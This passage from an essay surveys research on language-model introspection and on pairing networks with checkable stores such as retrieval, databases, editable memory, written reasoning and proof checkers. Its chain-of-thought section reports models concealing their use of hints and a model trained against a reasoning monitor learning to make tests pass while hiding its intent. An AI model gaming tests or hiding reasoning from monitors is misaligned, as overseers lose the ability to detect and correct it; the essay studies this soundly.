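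The controls also cast some doubt on detection itself. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to report an injection in *another* model as in itself. Even at a setting that gave much better results, it answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt that it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the genuine question, so some real detection probably remains, but a model's tendency to say yes makes detection easy to overestimate.

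To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could often tell ordinary trials from injected ones, but they also frequently classified the obsessive prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The models therefore seem to respond to unusual states in general, not specifically to interference with their activations.

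The models may still represent their own states. A person can notice that they feel tense without knowing whether the cause is coffee or bad news, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine internal monitor might likewise detect the content of a state but not its source. Lindsey also found that Claude models could often name a concept injected while they processed a sentence and still copy the sentence correctly. To do both, a model must keep the text and the injected content somewhat separate, although the injected vector's effect on word choice might explain the naming. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the Claude model Lindsey had used.

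### How detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. Some features in the layers just after the injection become more active as the disturbance gets stronger. These "evidence carriers" suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise push the model to answer no. A much simplified version is

gate = max(0, 1 − (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + …))

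where each *e* is the activity of one evidence carrier. With no injection the gate stays at 1 and the model denies detecting anything. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with what Lederman and Mahowald inferred from the answers.

Before developers trained it as a chatbot, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, detection appeared after *preference training*, which makes the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. Training on good answers alone did not produce it. Some of the training also seems to hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose sharply and false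 alarms rose a little.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without refusal | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, since the experiments used different concepts, strengths and ways of grading answers.

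Macar and colleagues argue that the mechanism is more than a tendency of certain vectors to make the model say yes. They tested pairs of easily detected concepts, adding the first concept minus the second in one case and the reverse in the other. For 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection in both cases. This would not happen if detection depended on a single direction *w*, because reversing a vector *v* flips the sign of *w* · *v*, so *v* and −*v* could not both set off a report.

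That rules out one trivial explanation, but not every mechanism that lacks a representation of the model's own states. The rule based on length, for example, passes the same test, because subtracting (4, 0, 0) from (1, 2, 2) leaves a vector of length 4.1, still above the threshold of 4. The real mechanism is much more elaborate, but that doesn't mean it represents the model's own states, just as adding sensors to a burglar alarm doesn't give it a description of the burglar.

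### Information that does not reach the answer

A network can hold information about its own state that never affects its report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their answers scored 0.5007 at separating real changes from sham trials. Yet for two of the models, linear probes on the activations classified trials as altered or unaltered with 95.8% and 75% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

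Training can teach a model to use the information in its answer. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly classified 100 altered trials and 100 sham trials, using directions that were not in its training data. One untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but reported lower confidence when Ferrara had altered its computation, which gave it a score of 0.647. The largest model he tested was much smaller than those in Lindsey's experiments, so his results don't contradict the finding that some large models can detect an injection.

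*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tracked a similar gap through training. The researchers gave models nine numbered sentences, altered the model's internal representation of one, and asked the model which it was. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of its basic training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

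However, even before any training, with random weights, a probe could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. The network's structure alone therefore leaves a trace of the change that later layers can detect. The injected vector was also four times as long as a typical activation, and injecting it a few layers later reduced the model's accuracy to 37.7%. A model may therefore succeed by detecting an obvious trace, which is no evidence that it can report on less obvious states.

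A more useful report about stored knowledge would be whether the model can recall a particular fact. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about this that another model's activations lack. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. The other model's activations were usually about as good, because models tend to have difficulty with the same questions. When the researchers tested only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

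So a network seems to hold some private information about what it can recall, perhaps faintly like a person's feeling that they know their own telephone number. But the probes detected this information, and the model may not use it when it states that it knows the answer.

### Reports on what training stored

An injected concept is briefly in a network's activations, whereas Minsky's argument was mostly about what a network stores in its weights. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that models can sometimes describe behaviour they have learned. For example, models they had trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure.

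Song and colleagues offer another explanation. The models' original training text probably links insecure code with people admitting to writing it. A model could therefore learn the description together with the behaviour, without inspecting itself. To rule this out, researchers need to test behaviour that nobody could describe from general knowledge.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used random preferences. They invented 100 characters and gave each a set of weights *p* for five features of some product. A character's score for an item is

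*U* = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*₅*x*₅

where each *x* is one feature on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a character choosing a washing machine has a weight of −0.8 for noise, −0.2 for price and 0 for everything else. A quiet, expensive machine with noise 0.1 and price 0.9 scores −0.26. A noisy, cheap one with the values reversed scores −0.74, so the character chooses the quiet one. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B only on such choices. In a separate conversation, where the model could not see any of its choices, they asked it to state the weights.

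Early in training, the model's choices already fitted the intended preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights implied by its choices. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller models learned to make the choices but not to describe them, and two of them tended to report the opposite of what they did.

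The difference seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. In the later version of the model, the relevant changes were five or six layers earlier than in the earlier one. A 14-billion-weight model could not report its preferences accurately after training in all 40 layers, but did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They suggest that a network can report information only if it appears early enough for the layers that put it into words to use it. Two-step questions can fail for a similar reason.

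They also measured which parts of the added weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. This is evidence that an accurate report comes from the same internal source as the behaviour it describes.

Whether these reports count as introspection depends on what the observer is allowed to know. Binder and colleagues require that another model could not derive the reported fact from the same training data. These reports don't meet that requirement, because anyone with the data could calculate the preferences. An observer who saw only the second conversation could not calculate them, so the information must have come from the weights. This comparison is more relevant to Minsky's purposes because it shows that a network trained only to use some knowledge can sometimes also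 state it. However, the result covers five numbers per character, and a model that states them correctly may be answering a question about the character without representing the preferences as something it has learned.

Researchers can also train for such reports directly. An *introspection adapter* is a small set of added weights meant to make a model describe behaviour it learned in earlier training. Its reports are convincing only for kinds of behaviour absent from the adapter's training examples, since it could otherwise learn a list of likely answers. Like Ferrara's fine-tuned model, a successful adapter would show only that the information was available, not that the original model could report it.

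### Would this be reflection?

Even a true report would not amount to reflection unless it could also change the system. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) tested whether models can deliberately change their activations. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn it received a score that a probe calculated from its activations. The model had to raise the score without knowing what the probe measured. Since the sentence stayed the same, the model could succeed only by changing its internal state.

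The effects were small and inconsistent across four open models and three sets of sentences. In one test, the reading from a probe for positive sentiment rose over time whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random.

Lindsey found that models had more control when the prompt named the target. Claude models represented aquariums more strongly when he told them to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence than when he told them not to. But following an instruction is a simpler ability, because the model doesn't have to discover anything about its own state. No model in these experiments found a mistaken belief in its weights and corrected it.

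Lindsey interprets the evidence as a limited and very unreliable form of introspection. He thinks it may improve, partly because the most capable models he tested did best. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so his figures may understate what current ones can do. Singh and colleagues reply that better detection would not answer their objection, because it would not be evidence of a separate process that represents the model's states. Atkinson and colleagues look for the opposite sign, an overlap between the parts that act and the parts that report. Both could be right if reports and behaviour draw on the same stored information, but reports then go through a separate further stage.

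An experiment could look for that stage in two networks that give the same answers for different reasons, like sets A and B in the three-weight example. Researchers could train two language models on the same data until one used a general rule about birds and the other only a rule about canaries. They would ask each model which rule it used before testing it on an unknown bird. Correct reports would show privileged access to a reason, because both rules fit the data and the answers so far. The sceptical reading would then be much harder to defend if disabling some part of a model spoiled its reports but left its answers about birds unchanged. That reading would be stronger if the reports were no better than guesses, or if nobody could find such a part in models that reported correctly. Reflection would also require the model with the canary rule to use its report to adopt the general rule,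 so that its answer about the unknown bird changed while its answers about canaries and ostriches stayed the same.

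## Combining formats so that knowledge can be checked

A network that can't reliably report what its weights contain can still be part of a system that keeps some of its knowledge in a more readable format. Minsky recommended such mixtures mainly because every method fails in some situations. *The Emotion Machine* gives the example of judging distance. People use an object's apparent size, the difference between the images in their two eyes, haze, shading, and their memory of where they last saw the object. Any of these clues can mislead, but people rarely walk into doors, because when one clue is missing, another is usually available. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the idea to a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s to copy structures made of children's blocks. They found that no single method of recognising the blocks worked well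 by itself.

Having several representations of the same thing is less useful if switching between them means starting again. Minsky therefore proposed linking their matching parts, and called the result a *panalogy*. For example, one description of a chair might record that the legs hold up the seat, and another that the legs raise a person to a comfortable height. Linking the legs in the two descriptions lets a mind that gets stuck on a question about comfort move straight to the physical structure.

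A system that combines formats also needs a way to decide when to switch between them. In his 1990 essay, Minsky assigned this decision to managing processes that receive only summaries of what the other parts seem to do, because the details would overwhelm them. Suppose a network labels a photograph "canary" and a database records that the animal in it weighs 110 kilograms. A managing process can detect from these summaries that one of them is wrong, without any information about how either part works. But if the network mislabels a goldfinch as a canary, the recorded weight will be plausible for a canary, and the process will detect no conflict.

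Singh wrote in 2003 that few people had tried to build much of this theory, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments. Developers now combine formats for more practical reasons, such as keeping a chatbot up to date. But the combination they choose also determines how much of a system's knowledge other processes can check.

### Citing documents

The most common combination is *retrieval-augmented generation*. A search program finds passages related to a question and puts them in the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Anyone can read a cited passage and judge whether it supports the answer. People can correct a fact by editing the document that contains it.

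That correction works only if the model uses the document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It can answer from its weights and then cite a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that people usually assume, without checking, that a cited document influenced the answer.

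Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages for each question and had it cite one after every sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from one of those sentences to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

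The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two Wikipedia-based question sets, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The model always gives the same answer to the same prompt in this setup, so the figure would be zero without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None was clearly better at citing, and one did slightly worse. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it might have missed a small improvement.

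Khan and Bhuyan slightly overstate their result when they describe these rates as the share of citations that are unfaithful. A citation that moves shows that the model can choose a source by matching words, but not that it had ignored the article about Ledger the first time. A citation that stays where it is could also have been chosen after the answer. A more direct test would change the cited passage, for example by replacing "Berlin" with "Bonn", and see whether the answer changes too.

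### Querying a database

A model can also translate a question into a database query and let the database find the answer. If someone asks which animals fly and the model's query omits the exceptions, the database will return ostriches as well as canaries. But anyone who reads the query can see what is missing, and another program could catch the mistake by running the query on a few animals with known answers.

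If the system shows the database's result directly, the answer can't come from the model's weights. If the model rewrites the result in its own words, someone has to compare the rewritten version with the original. In either case, the query doesn't record why the model interpreted the question as it did. A user who asks which birds fly may want a list of species or a list of the birds in a particular zoo, and the model can write a valid query for the wrong list.

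### Training a model to look facts up

A model with access to documents still has many facts in its weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start. Later work calls such systems *limited-memory language models*.

1. A large language model marks facts such as names and dates in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learns from these examples to mark them in the rest of the training text.
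2. Each fact goes into a database as an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769).
3. In the training text, a database lookup comes before each marked fact. Training ignores errors in predicting the value that the lookup returns, so it gives the model no direct reason to memorise it.
4. When the trained model needs such a fact, it writes out the entity and the relation. A program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value into the text.

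The database contained 54.6 million facts. A model with 382 million weights that used it to write short biographies got 31.9% of its claims right by the researchers' measure, against 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0%. In a test with another small model, looking up single facts worked better than ordinary retrieval of whole articles for biographies (23.9% against 20.1%), but much worse for completing factual statements (58.7% against 75.8%).

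The researchers deleted facts by removing entries from the database. They tested this on ten of 200 invented authors. Afterwards, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about those authors from the answers of a model that had never seen them, and the edited model performed as well as before on everything else. Methods that delete facts from weights usually do much worse, but invented authors are an easy case because no other text mentions them. With the whole database switched off, the 382-million-weight model still completed 38.5% of factual statements correctly. Some of these may have been easy guesses, but others were probably facts stored in its weights, which deleting a database entry would not remove.

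*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to fit every fact into an entity, a relation and a value. Its standard store contains about 240 million short pieces of text from Wikipedia, each linked to its source document. The model uses its activations at the current point in the text as the query, instead of writing one in words, and a program finds the entry with the most similar vector.

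The model, which has 360 million weights, scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. Without its store it scored 0.5, and an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text scored 1.3. The score of 21.7 is about the same as GPT-4o mini's and higher than the published score of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those much larger models were answering from memory, so the comparison shows how useful the store is rather than how capable the small model is.

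The model's queries are harder to check than those in the earlier system, because nobody can read them. Most of the errors that Feldman and colleagues analysed on one test came from retrieving the wrong entry. A person can see that the entry is wrong and which document it came from, but can't tell from the query why the model retrieved it. Feldman and colleagues also trained a version that wrote its queries as ordinary questions, but it was less accurate.

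The model also sometimes fails to look something up when it needs to. Forcing it to do so before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points. Even with an external store, the model therefore still has to judge whether it knows something.

### A separate memory that nobody can read

Some recent models have a separate memory that contains learned vectors instead of text. At each position, the model looks up a vector for each short sequence formed by the last few tokens and adds the result to its computation. DeepSeek introduced a version called Engram, and its V4.1-Flash model uses a similar design.

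Such a memory is easier to edit than ordinary weights because a program can tell exactly which vectors a sentence will use. But each vector corresponds to a sequence of words rather than a fact. "Can an ostrich" and "does an ostrich" share the vector for "an ostrich", but each also has its own vector for the full three-word sequence. Changing the vector for "can an ostrich" would correct only the question worded that way, while changing the shared vector would affect everything the model says after "an ostrich".

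Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, handle this by first generating many ways to express a fact. They work out how much the combined memory has to change for the model to give the new answer, then divide that change among the vectors by minimising

‖*AU* − *B*‖² + Σ *λ*ⱼ‖*u*ⱼ‖²

Here *A* records which expressions use which vectors, *B* contains the changes needed, and *U* contains the change *u*ⱼ to each vector. The penalty *λ*ⱼ is larger for short or common sequences. Suppose the combined memory for "can an ostrich" has to change by 1, and the penalties are 1 for "an ostrich" and 0.1 for the longer sequence. The best changes are about 0.08 for "an ostrich" and 0.83 for the longer sequence. Most of the correction goes where it will disturb the fewest other sentences, so the method needs many expressions to cover other wordings.

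The table shows the results after 2,000 corrections in a row, with a recent method that edits ordinary weights for comparison:

| Test | Before editing | Editing ordinary weights | Editing the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to the original wording | 9.5% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| New answer to a paraphrase | 11.2% | 67.1% | 97.0% |
| Right answer to unrelated questions | 86.8% | 63.5% | 85.2% |

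Failures are also easier to trace. For about 2% of the paraphrases, the model used none of the vectors changed for that fact, and these cases accounted for half of the paraphrase failures. On a second dataset, though, accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 41.6% to 38.3%. All these results come from one model.

This memory makes correction much easier but does little to make the knowledge legible. Nobody can search it for facts about ostriches or check whether two of its vectors conflict. The five kinds of store differ in whether people can read the query, the contents, or both:

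| Store | Query | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Words | Text |
| Ordinary database | A formal query | Rows |
| Limited-memory model, 2025 | An entity and a relation, in words | Short values |
| Limited-memory model, 2026 | A vector | Short pieces of text, with sources |
| Lookup memory | The last few tokens | Vectors |

### Reading a model's written reasoning

A chain of thought puts a model's intermediate steps into words that people and other programs can read, but these words may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. In these cases, the hint was mentioned in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and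 39% of DeepSeek R1's.

These figures are worrying, but a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. The text is more likely to matter when a problem has too many steps for the model to solve without it. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had trouble hiding their reasoning from a monitor on such tasks. Cai and colleagues' corrected facts give similar evidence. When questions combined several of these facts and the model had to answer directly, their method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. With a chain of thought, it was nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative. They suggest that writing down an intermediate fact makes the model look up the corrected vectors for the next step, which would make the written words part of the computation.

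In another 2025 experiment, OpenAI used one model to detect when another cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and about 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the cheating model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning them.

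Researchers call a model *monitorable* if its reasoning lets a monitor detect important facts about its behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A monitor that works on one model may therefore fail on the next. Researchers can test whether a model uses a particular step in its reasoning by changing that step and letting the model continue. If a chain of thought says that Alice's husband is Bob, and changing "Bob" to "Ben" doesn't change the date of birth the model gives for the husband, the model probably wasn't using that step.

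### Checking a proof

In mathematics, people can often check an answer without knowing how a model found it. A *proof checker*, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the premises and earlier steps according to fixed rules. To prove that Pip the canary breathes, a model could write that Pip is a bird, so Pip is an animal, so Pip breathes. Lean would check each step in the same way even if the model had guessed it.

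In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a neural network with Lean, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. To use a verified result, a mathematician has to trust only Lean and the formal statement of the theorem, not the network.

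The statement being proved still needs careful reading. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof, and a mistake in such a translation can lead to a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The checker also accepts whatever premises it receives, and if they contradict each other, it will accept a proof of anything. Proof checking therefore works best in mathematics and software, where people can state precisely what they want. It can't establish whether canaries breathe, and a checked proof reveals little about what else the network has learned.

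### Turning a picture into a table

Another combination uses networks for perception and ordinary programs for reasoning. In 2018 Kexin Yi and colleagues built a system of this kind to answer questions about computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Suppose the question is how many cubes are to the left of the red sphere:

1. One network finds the objects in the picture and enters each in a table, with columns for its shape, colour, size, material and position.
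2. A second network translates the question into a short program: find the red sphere, select everything to its left, keep the cubes and count them.
3. An ordinary interpreter runs this program on the table.

The system answered 99.8% of the questions correctly after its vision network was trained on 4,000 pictures and its translator began training on only 270 questions with matching programs. If it gives a wrong answer, someone can find the error by looking at the table and the program. The vision network is at fault if the table lists a cylinder as a cube, and the translator is at fault if the program counts spheres when the question asked for something else. The table can also be searched by shape or colour, and changing one entry affects only the answers that depend on it.

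The networks' mistakes remain hard to explain because the table doesn't record why the vision network mistook the cylinder for a cube. Somebody also had to choose the columns and operations in advance. When people wrote their own questions about the same pictures, accuracy fell to about two thirds, and many of these questions used words or ideas the system couldn't express. Cyc's developers faced a much larger version of this problem when they tried to write down common sense.

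### Explanations, audits and corrections

Outside research, people usually want transparency for a particular purpose. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment had found that her credit was not good enough. European data protection law entitled her to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case, C-203/22, that this meant an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. If the assessment company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give it to the relevant authority or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

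The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Suppose a company scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of euros to twice their years at the same address, then subtracting 10 for each missed payment, and requires a score of 40. Someone with an income of 35,000 euros, three years at one address and one missed payment scores 31, but would score 41 without the missed payment. The company can therefore tell the applicant that they would have passed without it. If the record of that payment is wrong, the applicant knows what to have corrected.

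This is the smallest-change problem that Barceló and colleagues studied. It is easy to solve for a linear score and can be very hard for a multilayer network, but a company can still look for a useful change by running the network again on altered data. It should do so even if the network is a language model that writes out its reasons. If the model cites the missed payment, that explanation may not describe how the model reached its result, but running the same application without the missed payment would show whether it affected the result.

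An audit asks about many decisions at once, such as whether a system treats people from different districts differently. Auditors can test any model by changing only the district in thousands of applications. With readable rules, they can also look for conditions that the test cases happened to miss. The options for each purpose are roughly these:

| Purpose | Short rules or a simple score | Network with external records | Network alone |
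|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one decision | Show the rules or the calculation | Show the records and test which ones matter | Test which changes to the input matter |
| Audit many decisions | Read the model and test it | Check the records and queries, and test the whole system | Test it, with help from probes and similar tools |
| Correct a mistake | Change the rule or the data | Change the record, then check that the answer follows | Edit or retrain it, then check for side effects |

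Rudin would use the first column for any high-stakes decision. She argued that legible models are often just as accurate. She also pointed out that an explanation added later can't match an opaque model in every case, because then it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person affected may not know whether theirs is one of them.

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell defended explaining a model's decisions afterwards, arguing that people can understand and challenge a decision if they know what would have changed it, even if nobody examines the model's inner workings. Such an explanation avoids part of Rudin's objection, because it covers only one case and anyone with access to the model can check it exactly. But many changes might have altered the result, and a company can choose to mention the least embarrassing one.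 The explanation also doesn't show whether the reason was a good one. For a model that predicts pneumonia deaths, it could be correct to say that a patient would have had a higher predicted risk without asthma, and a doctor who trusted the model might send that patient home.

Rudin has the better argument for decisions like the phone contract, where the data are a few meaningful facts about a person and people can explain, audit and correct a simple score. Her advice is harder to follow when the evidence is an X-ray or a long medical history, because a readable model may be much less accurate. A hospital could then use a network to record specific findings, such as a fracture or fluid in a lung, and apply readable rules to them. A doctor could check each finding against the image before accepting the result, although the list might leave out something else the network detected.
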